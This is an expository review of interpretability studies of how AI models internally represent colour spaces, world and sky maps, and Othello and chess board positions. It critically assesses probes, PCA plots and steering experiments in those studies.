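An even simpler alternative gives *R*, *G* and *B* a direction each, at right angles to one another, so the possible colours fill a cube. If the cube stands on its black corner, white is directly above black and the greys lie on the vertical diagonal between them. The six pure hues are spaced around this diagonal at 60° intervals, all at the same distance from it. Seen from above, the cube has the same hue circle as the double cone, although it is the sum of three one-dimensional features.

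The two solids differ in the height of the pure hues. In the double cone, all six are halfway between black and white. In the tilted cube, red, green and blue are a third of the way from black to white, while yellow, cyan and magenta are two thirds of the way. A plot of only hue and saturation can't show this difference.

### Colour words

Early research on colour in language models studied colour words. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared how models such as BERT represent single-word colour terms with the positions of colour chips in CIELAB, a standard colour space. Its axes are lightness, green–red and blue–yellow, and distances in it roughly match perceived differences in colour. One test compared the distances between terms in the two spaces, and another fitted a linear map from one space to the other. Both found a significant correspondence,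 which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

This was early evidence that text alone carries information about which colours look alike, but it is little evidence of the shape of models' colour representations. The distances could correlate even if a model captured only lightness or a few broad groups of hues. According to the paper, an exact match is unlikely because many factors besides perception influence how people use colour words.

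Colour words also make it hard to vary hue, saturation or lightness separately, because replacing one word with another usually changes all three. Pink, for example, is roughly a light red, and brown a dark orange. The comparison didn't vary saturation independently, which is hard to do with a small vocabulary of basic colour words.

*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) examined a much larger collection of longer, more varied colour descriptions and found that the match with colour space weakened when the descriptions were subjective or abstract. Even a human reader may be unable to match a description based on a mood to a definite colour, so a poor match doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a colour space.

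### Hex codes

A hex code gives a colour's red, green and blue amounts as pairs of digits in base 16, from 00 for none to FF for the maximum. Pure red is #FF0000 and a middle grey is #808080. Hex codes let researchers choose any combination of hue, saturation and lightness, but the prompt then contains the colour's red, green and blue values. A model that represented these three numbers along three directions would produce the tilted cube, including its hue circle, even if it had learned nothing about how colours look or what people call them.

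Bhalla and colleagues found the bowl-shaped paraboloid in Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last word of prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color". They describe the shape as having a circular hue dimension and a lightness dimension. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) also includes saturation, saying in a one-line summary that colours form an "HSL manifold".

A paraboloid is a surface, so it has only two independent coordinates, and height on it is determined by distance from the axis. If the two coordinates are hue and lightness, colours that differ only in saturation should land at the same point. The activations may well have some spread around the surface that this description leaves out. Bhalla and colleagues don't report varying saturation separately from hue and lightness, so their result doesn't show whether Llama represents all three.

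Testing greys would help to distinguish a bowl from a double cone, because hue vanishes at a single point in a bowl but along a whole axis in a double cone. If prompts with grey codes from #000000 to #FFFFFF produced a line rising through the centre of the hue circle, that would favour a solid over a bowl.

The steering experiment, in which the output probabilities changed smoothly, also tested only hue. Bhalla and colleagues divided the hue circle into 5 to 10 equal ranges and steered between the average activations for each range, so each average combined vivid and muted colours of similar hue. They kept enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance and measured the probabilities of seven colour names from red to purple.

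This is good evidence that the model uses the hue coordinate, at least to choose a colour name. It isn't evidence about saturation, since the averages differed by hue and the seven names didn't include grey, white, pink or brown. The activation came from the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to name the colour, so positions between two hues may represent similar probabilities for two names rather than an intermediate colour, as with the weekday ring for answers.

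Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that a model connects hex codes with actual colours. They embedded the codes with Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts or images into vectors. They recovered a colour loop from only eight entries of a sparse autoencoder, and it resembled the PCA plot of the full embeddings. They looked for entries that seemed related to colour and avoided ones that responded to patterns of digits.

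For each entry, Peng and colleagues also listed the five texts and five artworks that activated it most, out of about 90 million texts and 116,000 images. The examples suggest that the same entries respond to colours in hex codes, in several languages and in paintings, which would be hard to explain if the entries tracked only digits. But top examples can make an entry look more consistent than it is, and Peng and colleagues caution that they don't estimate how well the entries work in general.

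The selection of colours makes the shape itself less informative. Peng and colleagues began with 765 distinct codes and used HSV, a close relative of HSL that replaces lightness with value (*M*, the largest of the three amounts). Saturation in HSV is (*M* − *m*)/*M*. They kept only the 374 colours with a saturation of at least 0.60 and a value of at least 0.50. Every colour they kept therefore has an *M* − *m* of at least 0.3, so the data has a hole around the grey axis before any model is involved. Saturation varied within a limited range, but not independently of the other coordinates, and the plots can't show what happens to hue at grey.

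The eight entries also don't settle whether the model represents hue with opponent axes or as a continuous feature. Entries with only positive strengths would need four directions to cover two opponent axes, one each for red, green, blue and yellow. Having eight entries might mean that the autoencoder divides the hue circle more finely than that, but Peng and colleagues chose the eight by inspection, so the number is weak evidence.

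Comparing pure red with pure green could help to show whether a model's lightness axis reflects how colours look or only the arithmetic of their hex codes. HSL gives both colours a lightness of 0.5, and the tilted cube places both a third of the way up, but people see the green as much lighter. On CIELAB's lightness scale from 0 to 100, green is at about 88 and red at about 53. If a language model placed #00FF00 well above #FF0000 on its lightness axis, the digits alone would not explain the difference.

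### Pixels in an image generator

The most complete evidence comes from *The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader and colleagues, 2026), a study of FLUX.1 [Dev], which generates images from text. FLUX's encoder compresses an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch, and its decoder turns such a grid back into pixels. To create an image, a transformer starts with a grid of random noise and changes it step by step, guided by the text, and the decoder then turns the result into an image. Pach and colleagues found the colour geometry in the space of these patch vectors, not in the transformer's own layers.

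They encoded 400 images that each showed a single plain colour, averaged the patches of each image and applied PCA. Three components accounted for 100% of the variance. The first ran from light to dark, and the other two formed a circle of hues, with saturation as the distance from the centre. The same analysis of three other image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, also gave three components with a similar arrangement.

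The study by Pach and colleagues is the clearest case of saturation being varied independently of hue. They sampled colours uniformly in HSV, so every hue came in vivid, muted and nearly grey versions. Saturation was also independent of HSV value, but not quite of lightness, because a fully saturated HSV colour has an HSL lightness of at most 0.5, while a grey can have any lightness up to 1.

The result therefore supports a filled solid with a grey axis, not just a ring, but it doesn't establish that the solid is a single feature. If the encoder mapped *R*, *G* and *B* to three fixed directions, three components would also explain all the variance, and the colours would form the tilted cube. Such a mapping would be a natural explanation for the 100%, since a more curved one would probably take up more than three dimensions.

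Pach and colleagues call the shape a bicone, or double cone, but they partly built that shape into their formulas. They use the encoded positions of eight colours as landmarks: black, white and six pure hues. Lightness is the position along the line from black to white. Hue is the angle around that line, interpolated between the nearest two landmarks. Saturation is the distance from the line, divided by the largest distance that a bicone would allow at that lightness. They assume that the six hues lie on the bicone's equator. Measuring where the six hues fall along the line from black to white would show whether the bicone or the cube fits better.

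While FLUX is generating an image, a patch's distance from grey also depends on the step. Patches start close to grey and move outwards over 50 steps. In a set of 26 images of coloured walls, the average spread along each of the three axes at step 10 was about 12% of its final value. The colours kept roughly the same relative positions as the spread increased. The same distance from grey can therefore indicate a vivid colour at an early step or a muted one later, so Pach and colleagues rescale the positions according to the step before reading the colour.

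After this correction, the three coordinates predicted the final colour well. Pach and colleagues measured the error in CIEDE2000 units, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. For the average colour of the walls, the error at step 10 was 9, compared with 23 when they used FLUX's own decoder on the unfinished image. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because they calculated the corrections from the same 26 images. The error at the last step was still 7, so the simple formulas don't describe the space exactly.

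### Changing the colours

Pach and colleagues also changed colours during generation in two ways. One method adds the same vector to every patch, which treats the colour space as a set of straight axes. The other changes hue by rotating the patches around the grey axis, saturation by moving them towards or away from it, and lightness by shifting them along it.

Early in generation, rotation had little effect because the patches were still near the centre. Adding a vector worked at that stage, but adding it too late could remove texture, probably because it unintentionally changed the saturation of some patches. A mixture of the two worked best at around steps 8 to 10. Both methods can therefore be used in this space, and the choice between them depends more on the stage of generation than on which coordinates the model uses.

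The main test used the colour task of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated images match a description, but the prompts named only the object and not its colour. With these prompts, FLUX produced the required colour 9% of the time. Changing the whole image in the colour subspace raised this to 72%, close to the 79% it achieved when the prompt named the colour.

A more precise test used 4,080 generated images covering 20 objects and 51 target colours. When the prompt named the colour, the average hue error was 30°. Changing only the patches that belonged to the object reduced this to 14°, and reduced the lightness error from 14% to 6%. The saturation error fell less, from 43% to 37%. On a set of 300 images, the same method matched the target colours better than five alternatives, including generating 50 images and keeping the best match.

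The errors for different kinds of colour fit the geometry surprisingly well. The table compares naming the colour in the prompt with changing the object's patches.

| Target colours | Example | Distance from grey axis | Hue error: prompt / patches | Saturation error: prompt / patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | #FF0000 | 1 | 28° / 8° | 51% / 28% |
| Muted | #BF4040 | 0.5 | 28° / 16° | 21% / 19% |
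| Light | #FF7F7F | 0.5 | 30° / 16° | 54% / 53% |
| Dark | #7F0000 | 0.5 | 22° / 16° | 53% / 55% |

The intervention's hue error is twice as large for muted, light and dark colours, which are half as far from the grey axis as vivid ones. This would be expected if the intervention missed its target by about the same distance everywhere in the colour solid, because the same miss covers twice the angle at half the distance from the axis. The error from prompting does not show this pattern.

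The poor control of saturation in light and dark colours has a similar explanation. At a lightness of 0.25 or 0.75, the double cone is half as wide as in the middle, so missing the target by the same distance produces twice the saturation error. The measured saturation errors of 53% and 55% are almost double the 28% for bright colours. Much of the poor control may therefore come from measuring errors in HSL rather than from a lack of saturation information in FLUX.

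The demonstrations of controlling saturation alone are only visual. Pach and colleagues steered an image from blue to grey in six stages. The first target colour is slightly darker than the others, which differ almost entirely in saturation. The images follow the targets, but there is no separate measurement of whether hue and lightness stayed constant.

The interventions do show that the transformer responds to these coordinates, because it had about 40 steps left in which to undo the change and didn't. It also adapted the rest of the scene to match. When Pach and colleagues recoloured a crystal ball on a table, its reflection and the smoke around it changed colour too.

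This still doesn't show whether there is one feature or two opponent axes. In CIELAB, the patch-based method had average errors of 0.23 on the red–green axis and 0.21 on the blue–yellow axis. Neither was clearly easier to control, which is compatible with both accounts. A more informative test would be whether parts of the transformer respond to only one of these axes, and whether they do so more often than for arbitrary axes through grey.

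### Pixels in a vision-language model

Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, is closer to the language models discussed earlier. UKP Lab's *Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL*, a notebook that applies the SMDS method of Tiblias and colleagues, tested whether the model's activations arrange hues in a circle. It used one set of 60 simple colour images, with hues 6° apart, and another of 360 textured images, with hues 1° apart. The images were labelled only by hue, so the analysis can't show how the model represents saturation or lightness.

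UKP Lab fitted a circle, a semicircle and a straight line to four fifths of the images, then scored each shape on the remaining fifth. A score of 1 is a perfect fit. The circle scored highest on the simple images, with 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the semicircle and 0.65 for the line. It also scored highest on the textured images, where the scores were 0.94, 0.80 and 0.69.

Cross-validation within the training images gave a different ranking. For the simple images, the circle scored lowest at 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the semicircle and 0.68 for the line. For the textured images, the circle and the line both scored 0.53, below the semicircle's 0.60. The difference in ranking may be due to how the images were split. The final test held out every fifth hue, so each test image had close neighbours in the training set. Holding out a whole section of the hue circle would be a harder test of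 whether the model has a circular arrangement.

The choice of layer is also poorly justified. UKP Lab selected layer 27, the last of the 28 it scanned, because the circle fitted best there. But this scan used the same images for fitting and scoring. Each activation has 2,048 numbers, far more than the 60 or 360 images, so a nearly perfect fit was possible regardless of what the model represented.

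The notebook includes a steering test that moves the average activation for blue 85% of the way towards that for red. A linear decoder, trained on the same images, then converts the result into red, green and blue amounts. The notebook presents this as a causal intervention, but the changed activation never passes through the rest of Qwen. Because the decoder is linear and fits its training images perfectly, it has to return 85% red and 15% blue, or (0.85, 0, 0.15). That colour has a hue of 349.4°, the value reported for both sets of images. Random activations would have given the same hue if the decoder had fitted them perfectly too.

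A real intervention would put the changed activation back into Qwen and ask it to name or describe the colour. If the images varied in saturation and lightness as well as hue, the experiment could also test whether a fixed red–green shift works equally well on vivid colours, muted colours and greys. It should if Qwen represents colour along opponent axes, whereas a hue ring of constant size has no sensible position for greys.

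## Do language models hold maps of the Earth and the sky?

Language models encode roughly where places are, and researchers can turn the models' activations into a recognisable map of the world. But separate features for latitude and longitude would give the same flat map, and features for individual countries would give a good approximation of it. A spherical map would be better evidence that a single feature encodes both coordinates, because separate latitude and longitude features can't form a sphere. Several large models seem to arrange stars and constellations on a sphere when a prompt asks what lies near them. However, the experiments didn't test whether the models use this arrangement, and the results don't exclude a cylinder, which would consist of two separate features.

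### Latitude and longitude from place names

The best-known result comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, including towns, lakes and buildings. They ran each name through Meta's Llama 2 models, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For comparison, they also trained small neural networks as probes, which can learn curved relationships. The table gives the *R*² of both kinds of probe on places left out of training.

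| Model | World: linear / network | United States: linear / network | New York City: linear / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.31 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a question about the place's location made little difference, so the name alone is enough for the model to retrieve a rough position. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

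Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space linearly, because the neural networks did hardly any better than the linear probes. This result doesn't show that the map is flat. If places were spread evenly around a ring, a linear probe could explain 6/π², or 61%, of the variation in longitude. Most of its errors would be near the 180° meridian, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. Few real places are near that line, so a linear probe could do much better than 61% even if the model arranged places on a sphere.

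A flat map is also the weakest evidence for a single two-dimensional feature, because two unrelated one-dimensional features would produce the same activations and probe scores.

### Countries or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more serious objection themselves. The models might have only a feature for each country, and a probe could produce a map by weighting each feature by its country's latitude or longitude.

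To test this, they trained probes with one country, US state or New York borough left out at a time. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, leaving out the place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out its state raised it from 0.12 to 0.19, and leaving out its borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing.

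The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models have learned spatial features, but features for larger regions could also explain it, as they acknowledge. For example, a probe trained without Portugal could still use a feature for southern Europe to place it. They suspect the real structure is a mesh, in which the model represents each place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales.

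Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed that a probe could score highly from country information alone. Placing every location at the average position of its country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.88 he obtained with a probe on Llama 2 7B. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When he left a whole continent out of the training data, the probe did worse than predicting the continent's average position for every place.

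A linear probe can also recover much of the map without a language model. Barenholtz applied one to vectors that represent Wikipedia articles by the words and links around them, and it reached an *R*² of 0.79. On the same places, Llama 2 7B reached 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude. Its median error was also much smaller, at about 760 km compared with 2,450 km. The comparison favours the article vectors, because each belongs to a known place, whereas Llama has to identify the place from its name.

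One of his results supports the idea that Llama represents coordinates. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The same probe direction therefore tracks north and south inside many different countries. Features for whole countries can't explain this, though features for states and provinces might.

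### Changing the position

Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. They set one of these neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B and looked for the texts where the model's predictions worsened most. Several were sentences like one that called a place "one of the oldest cities in Europe", where the word to predict was "Europe". This suggests that the model uses the neuron, but the neuron could be a detector for Europe rather than part of a coordinate system. They steered the model with a neuron for dates, but not with these neurons.

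Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the positions of cities in the activations of GPT-Neo, an early open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that ended "is located in the country of". At the city's name, they moved the layer 12 activation in 80 small steps to bring the position decoded by a probe closer to the city's true position. The model's accuracy at naming the country rose by only 0.2 percentage points. When they moved the activation the other way, accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero.

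The small gain may mean that the model already had all the spatial information it could use. The large loss is hard to interpret, because pushing an activation away from a point has no natural stopping place and may take it outside the range that the model can process. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random change of the same size for this test.

They also moved Tokyo's activation towards the position of Buenos Aires. In a separate classifier, trained to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's prediction.

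*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the GPT-Neo experiment as strengthening or weakening the match between the activations and the real layout of cities. But if the probe's directions are weighted sums of country features, moving along them also strengthens some of those features and weakens others, which would change the model's answer in the same way. Asking the model for the country can't distinguish between the two explanations. A more informative test would shift a city's represented position a few hundred kilometres within its country and ask the model which of two towns is nearer.

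### Why a sphere is different

On a sphere of radius 1, a place with latitude φ and longitude λ is at

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ).

Each of the first two coordinates is a function of latitude times a function of longitude, so the effect of longitude depends on latitude. At the equator, going 90° east moves the point by 1.41 in a straight line. At 60° north, the same change in longitude moves it by 0.71, and at the pole the point doesn't move. In an additive code, the same change in longitude would move the point by the same vector at every latitude.

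Combining two separate lines or rings cannot produce a shape that closes at the poles in this way. An evenly covered sphere is also irreducible under Engels and colleagues' definition. However we rotate the sphere, a point's height determines its distance from the vertical axis, so the coordinates are never independent.

But a sphere rules out two separate features, not three. A model could have one linear feature for each of the three axes through the Earth's centre, much as it could have separate features for red, green and blue. The three values would depend on one another only because real places lie on the Earth's surface. Engels and colleagues' definition would count the three as a single feature, even if every later layer read the three directions separately.

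### Curvature in maps of the Earth

Tiblias and colleagues compared four layouts for cities: a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere with straight-line distances through it, and a layout based on the shortest distances over the Earth's surface. They told each model where three people lived and asked who lived closest to one of them. The sphere with straight-line distances fitted best in all three models they tested, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B. Its stress was 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the other layouts.

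That margin may partly reflect the scoring. If every pair of points were the same distance apart, the stress would be about 0.11 for an evenly covered sphere and 0.22 for a flat map twice as wide as it is high. Activations with no geography in them would score worse than this, because three dimensions can't hold many equally spaced points, but the sphere would probably still have an advantage. Tiblias and colleagues report shuffled-label results for their time tasks but not for the cities.

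The models also chose the right person only 49–55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two remaining people. As with durations, the activations may contain the layout without the model using it to answer. The noise experiments covered only the time tasks.

Chen and colleagues tried to account for the Earth's curvature by changing how they trained the probe. An ordinary probe treats 179° east and 179° west as almost a full turn apart, so they scored predictions by great-circle distance instead. The map from GPT-Neo improved, and Chinese and Japanese cities no longer overlapped. They took this as evidence that the model encodes the geometry of the Earth as well as latitude and longitude. However, their linear probe still output only latitude and longitude. The new score changed which errors training penalised most, which could improve the map even if the activations encoded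 only a flat map.

One result also hints that longitude wraps round. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. They split cities into three stretches of longitude and ranked the cities in each stretch along its own axis. For the stretch from Tokyo east to Manhattan, which crosses the 180° meridian, the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true order. If the model represented longitude as a single straight line, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would reverse the order of the cities on each side of the Pacific, and the correlation would be about zero at best.

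Feuerstein and colleagues treat the result as preliminary and didn't fit a circle. The texts included each city's country, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each text resembles the ones for Tokyo and Manhattan. A closed ring would also be compatible with a cylinder.

### The night sky

The sky is a better subject than the Earth for finding a sphere in a model's activations, because stars and constellations lie in every direction, while few well-known places are near the poles or in the middle of the Pacific. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 others such as the Crab Nebula. They put each object into 25 prompts that didn't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and ran these through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

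They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, reduced it to a few principal components, and used linear regression to predict the object's three coordinates on a sphere. They tested this by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position with a regression fitted to the others. In six of the seven models, the best fits explained 65–85% of the variance, with a median error of 12–21°. Random guessing would give a median error of 90°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°, so the map is usually accurate to within a constellation or two.

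Leaving out one object is a fairly easy test. When the regression predicts the position of Betelgeuse, it has already been fitted to Orion, the constellation that contains it, so a model could pass by representing constellations without representing where they are. But unrelated constellation features would not fit these results well. Eight principal components were enough, so the regression had only 24 weights and three constants. If the 88 constellations had equally strong, perpendicular directions, eight components would capture only about a tenth of the variation in position. Much of the spherical layout must therefore be in the activations themselves, rather than constructed by the regression, as it could have been with thousands of weights. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a stronger test.

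The layout depends heavily on the prompt. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the test with prompts such as "the age of X is estimated to be" and "X is known for", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. The top 32 contained a little, which faded in later layers. The researchers had also started with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that gave better results, so the headline scores are somewhat optimistic.

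One explanation is that the sphere represents the answers the model is likely to give. At the end of "the closest constellation to X is", the model is about to output the name of a neighbour, and objects close together in the sky share many neighbours. If this makes the similarity between activations fall smoothly with distance across the sky, the first three principal components will roughly be the three coordinates of a sphere, for the same reason that PCA turns a temperature scale into an arch. The sphere would resemble the weekday ring in late layers, where positions between two days represent uncertainty between two names. This would also explain why the sphere almost disappears when the question is about something else. However, the activations came only from the end of each prompt, so the model may also store a position at the object's name.

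The models can locate objects in the sky far more accurately than this map suggests. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the models for coordinates, letting those that can reason before answering do so, and the models placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions. The models may recall the coordinates as digits, without using the map.

Results from the seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, make this more likely. Its activations contained much less of the spherical layout than the others', yet it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions when asked directly. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suspected that their plain prompts were unfamiliar to a model trained on a special conversation format, but the map became even weaker when they used that format. A model can therefore give accurate coordinates without a prominent map of this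 kind.

They ran no interventions, so it isn't clear whether the map affects the output of the other six models either. A direct test would move the activation for Orion along the sphere to the position of Scorpius and check whether the model then names the neighbours of Scorpius. Doing this both at the object's name and at the end of the prompt would help distinguish a stored position from a set of likely answers.

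### Sphere, chart or cylinder

Star catalogues give positions as two numbers, declination (the sky's latitude) and right ascension (its longitude, from 0° to 360°). A model that had learned these numbers might arrange the sky as a flat chart. Stars that are close together in the sky but on either side of the 0° line would then be at opposite edges of the chart.

To look for a flat chart, Berdnikov and Liokumovich calculated the squared distance between the activations of every pair of objects, and modelled it as a weighted sum of the squared differences in right ascension, declination and each of the sphere's three coordinates. Declination is almost the same as the sphere's vertical coordinate, so the method couldn't separate those two. Right ascension can be told apart from the sphere's coordinates, and its weight in the top eight components was zero or negative, while the sphere's other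 two coordinates had clearly positive weights. This is good evidence against a flat chart in those components. They also looked for a three-dimensional map that included the distance to each star, and found no consistent sign of one.

They did not test a cylinder, and that comparison matters more for deciding whether the map is one feature. A cylinder pairs a ring for right ascension with a line for declination, so it is an additive code. It has no break at 0°, and its two ring coordinates are strongly correlated with two of the sphere's coordinates. A cylinder would therefore also pass the test against a flat chart.

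| Arrangement | Objects on either side of the 0° line | Objects 180° apart in right ascension | Features for the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat chart | At opposite edges | Equally far apart at every declination | Two |
| Cylinder | Close together | Equally far apart at every declination | Two |
| Sphere | Close together | Half as far apart at 60° north as at the equator | One |

The regression scores can't exclude a cylinder either. If the objects covered the sky evenly, a perfect cylinder would explain about 95% of the variance in the sphere's coordinates, more than any of the models achieved. The two shapes differ mainly near the poles, so the most useful test would compare pairs of objects on opposite sides of a pole with pairs on opposite sides of the equator. The existing activations should be enough for this.

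Berdnikov and Liokumovich say their sphere is, to their knowledge, the first irreducible curved feature with more than one dimension found in a language model. That claim is doubtful, because Tiblias and colleagues had already reported a spherical fit for cities, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich don't mention. Bhalla and colleagues' bowl of colours is another curved surface. The evidence in the sky study is better than in the work on cities, because the sky study used more capable models and found the layout in the strongest components of the activations.

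The claim of irreducibility is based only on the shape, since they didn't calculate the separability or mixture index that Engels and colleagues proposed. A true sphere would satisfy the definition, but a cylinder would not if the objects' right ascensions and declinations were independent.

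## How are board squares and game positions represented?

Small models trained on Othello moves represent the whole board in about a hundred dimensions, not two. Editing that representation changes their predicted moves in the expected way. Neighbouring squares tend to have more similar directions than distant ones, but the squares don't form a flat grid. Plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations do show a flat grid when the prompt is a random walk over a grid of words, though the grid in the plots may be a side effect of how the model copies earlier words.

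### Squares and whole boards

"Board position" can mean either the location of one square, which takes two coordinates (row and column), or the arrangement of all the pieces. An Othello board has 64 squares, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are 3⁶⁴ conceivable arrangements, or about 3 × 10³⁰. Describing an arrangement takes 64 values, one for each square, so it is far from two-dimensional.

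The way a model stores an arrangement of pieces may also reflect where the squares are on the board. Suppose the model has one direction for "D4 holds a black disc" and another for "D5 holds a black disc". These directions could be as unrelated as those for any two facts, or they could be similar because the squares are adjacent. A row-and-column layout would show up only if adjacent squares had similar directions.

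### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start full. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of a board.

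After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the contents of each square. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while small neural networks got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear way.

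Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes were more accurate when they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. The best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so knowing only the owner or only the turn doesn't help determine its colour. In the additive test, colour is a pure interaction between owner and turn, so no weighted sum of the two can produce it. The same representation can therefore look linear or nonlinear depending on whether discs are labelled by owner or by colour.

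Both groups also tested whether the model uses the board it represents. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe detected a different disc on one square. After the edit, the model's predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

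Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and emptying a square reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions to choose its moves, much stronger than the evidence that language models use most of their maps and colour spaces.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that linear probes can recover the board even from an Othello-GPT with one layer. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the approach to chess, where a square can be empty or hold any of 12 kinds of piece. The chess models learned from the text of real games. Linear probes recovered the board from their activations, and editing the models' representation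 of the board changed their moves.

### Attaching a disc to a square

An additive code, which sums a vector for each square and a vector for each kind of disc, can't represent a board because it doesn't record which disc is on which square. If a board had only two squares, A1 and A2, with my disc on one and yours on the other, the sum would be the same whichever disc was on A1.

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vectors instead, in what he called a tensor product representation. For example, suppose the vectors are:

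- *r*(A1) = (1, 0) and *r*(A2) = (0.6, 0.8) for the squares
- *f*(mine) = (1, 0) and *f*(yours) = (0, 1) for the discs

The tensor product of a square vector and a disc vector is a 2 × 2 table that multiplies each number in the first by each number in the second. The whole board is the sum of the tables for its squares. If my disc is on A1 and yours is on A2, the sum is:

| | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|
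| First number of the square vector | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second number of the square vector | 0 | 0.8 |

To find out what is on a square, we multiply each row of the table by the matching number in the square's vector and add the results. For A1 this gives a score of 1 for "mine" and 0.6 for "yours". For A2 it gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 for "mine" and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 for "yours". For both squares, the label with the higher score is correct.

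The wrong answers score 0.6 instead of 0 because the two square vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Similar vectors for neighbouring squares therefore cause interference. Perpendicular vectors would avoid it, but then a square's vector would be no closer to its neighbour's than to any other square's.

A code of this kind can't use a perfectly flat grid of square vectors. On a flat grid, the step from A1 to A2 is the same as the step from B1 to B2, so *r*(A1) + *r*(B2) = *r*(A2) + *r*(B1). If my discs are on A1 and B2 and yours are on A2 and B1, swapping the owners of all four discs leaves the table unchanged. The code can tell such boards apart only if the grid bends into other dimensions, though it may still look flat in a plot of its first two principal components.

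### Do the squares form a grid?

Li and colleagues looked for a board layout by applying PCA to their probes' weights, with one vector per square, and the squares formed a rough version of the board. But probes trained on an Othello-GPT with random weights also gave a jumbled grid, so the games must account for some of the pattern. A random network still carries information about which moves have occurred. Moves near D4 help predict what is on D4, and many of them also help predict what is on the neighbouring square D5, so the two probes may end up with similar weights.

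Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with the "mine, yours, empty" probes and found a much clearer grid, in which rows and columns formed roughly straight lines. They didn't test whether the model uses this layout, and they acknowledged that the probing method may have produced part of it.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, addressed the question more directly. An ordinary set of probes has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and contents. Their probe instead learns a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each kind of contents, and a linear map that turns an activation into a table *B*. The score for contents *c* on square *s* is

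*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀.

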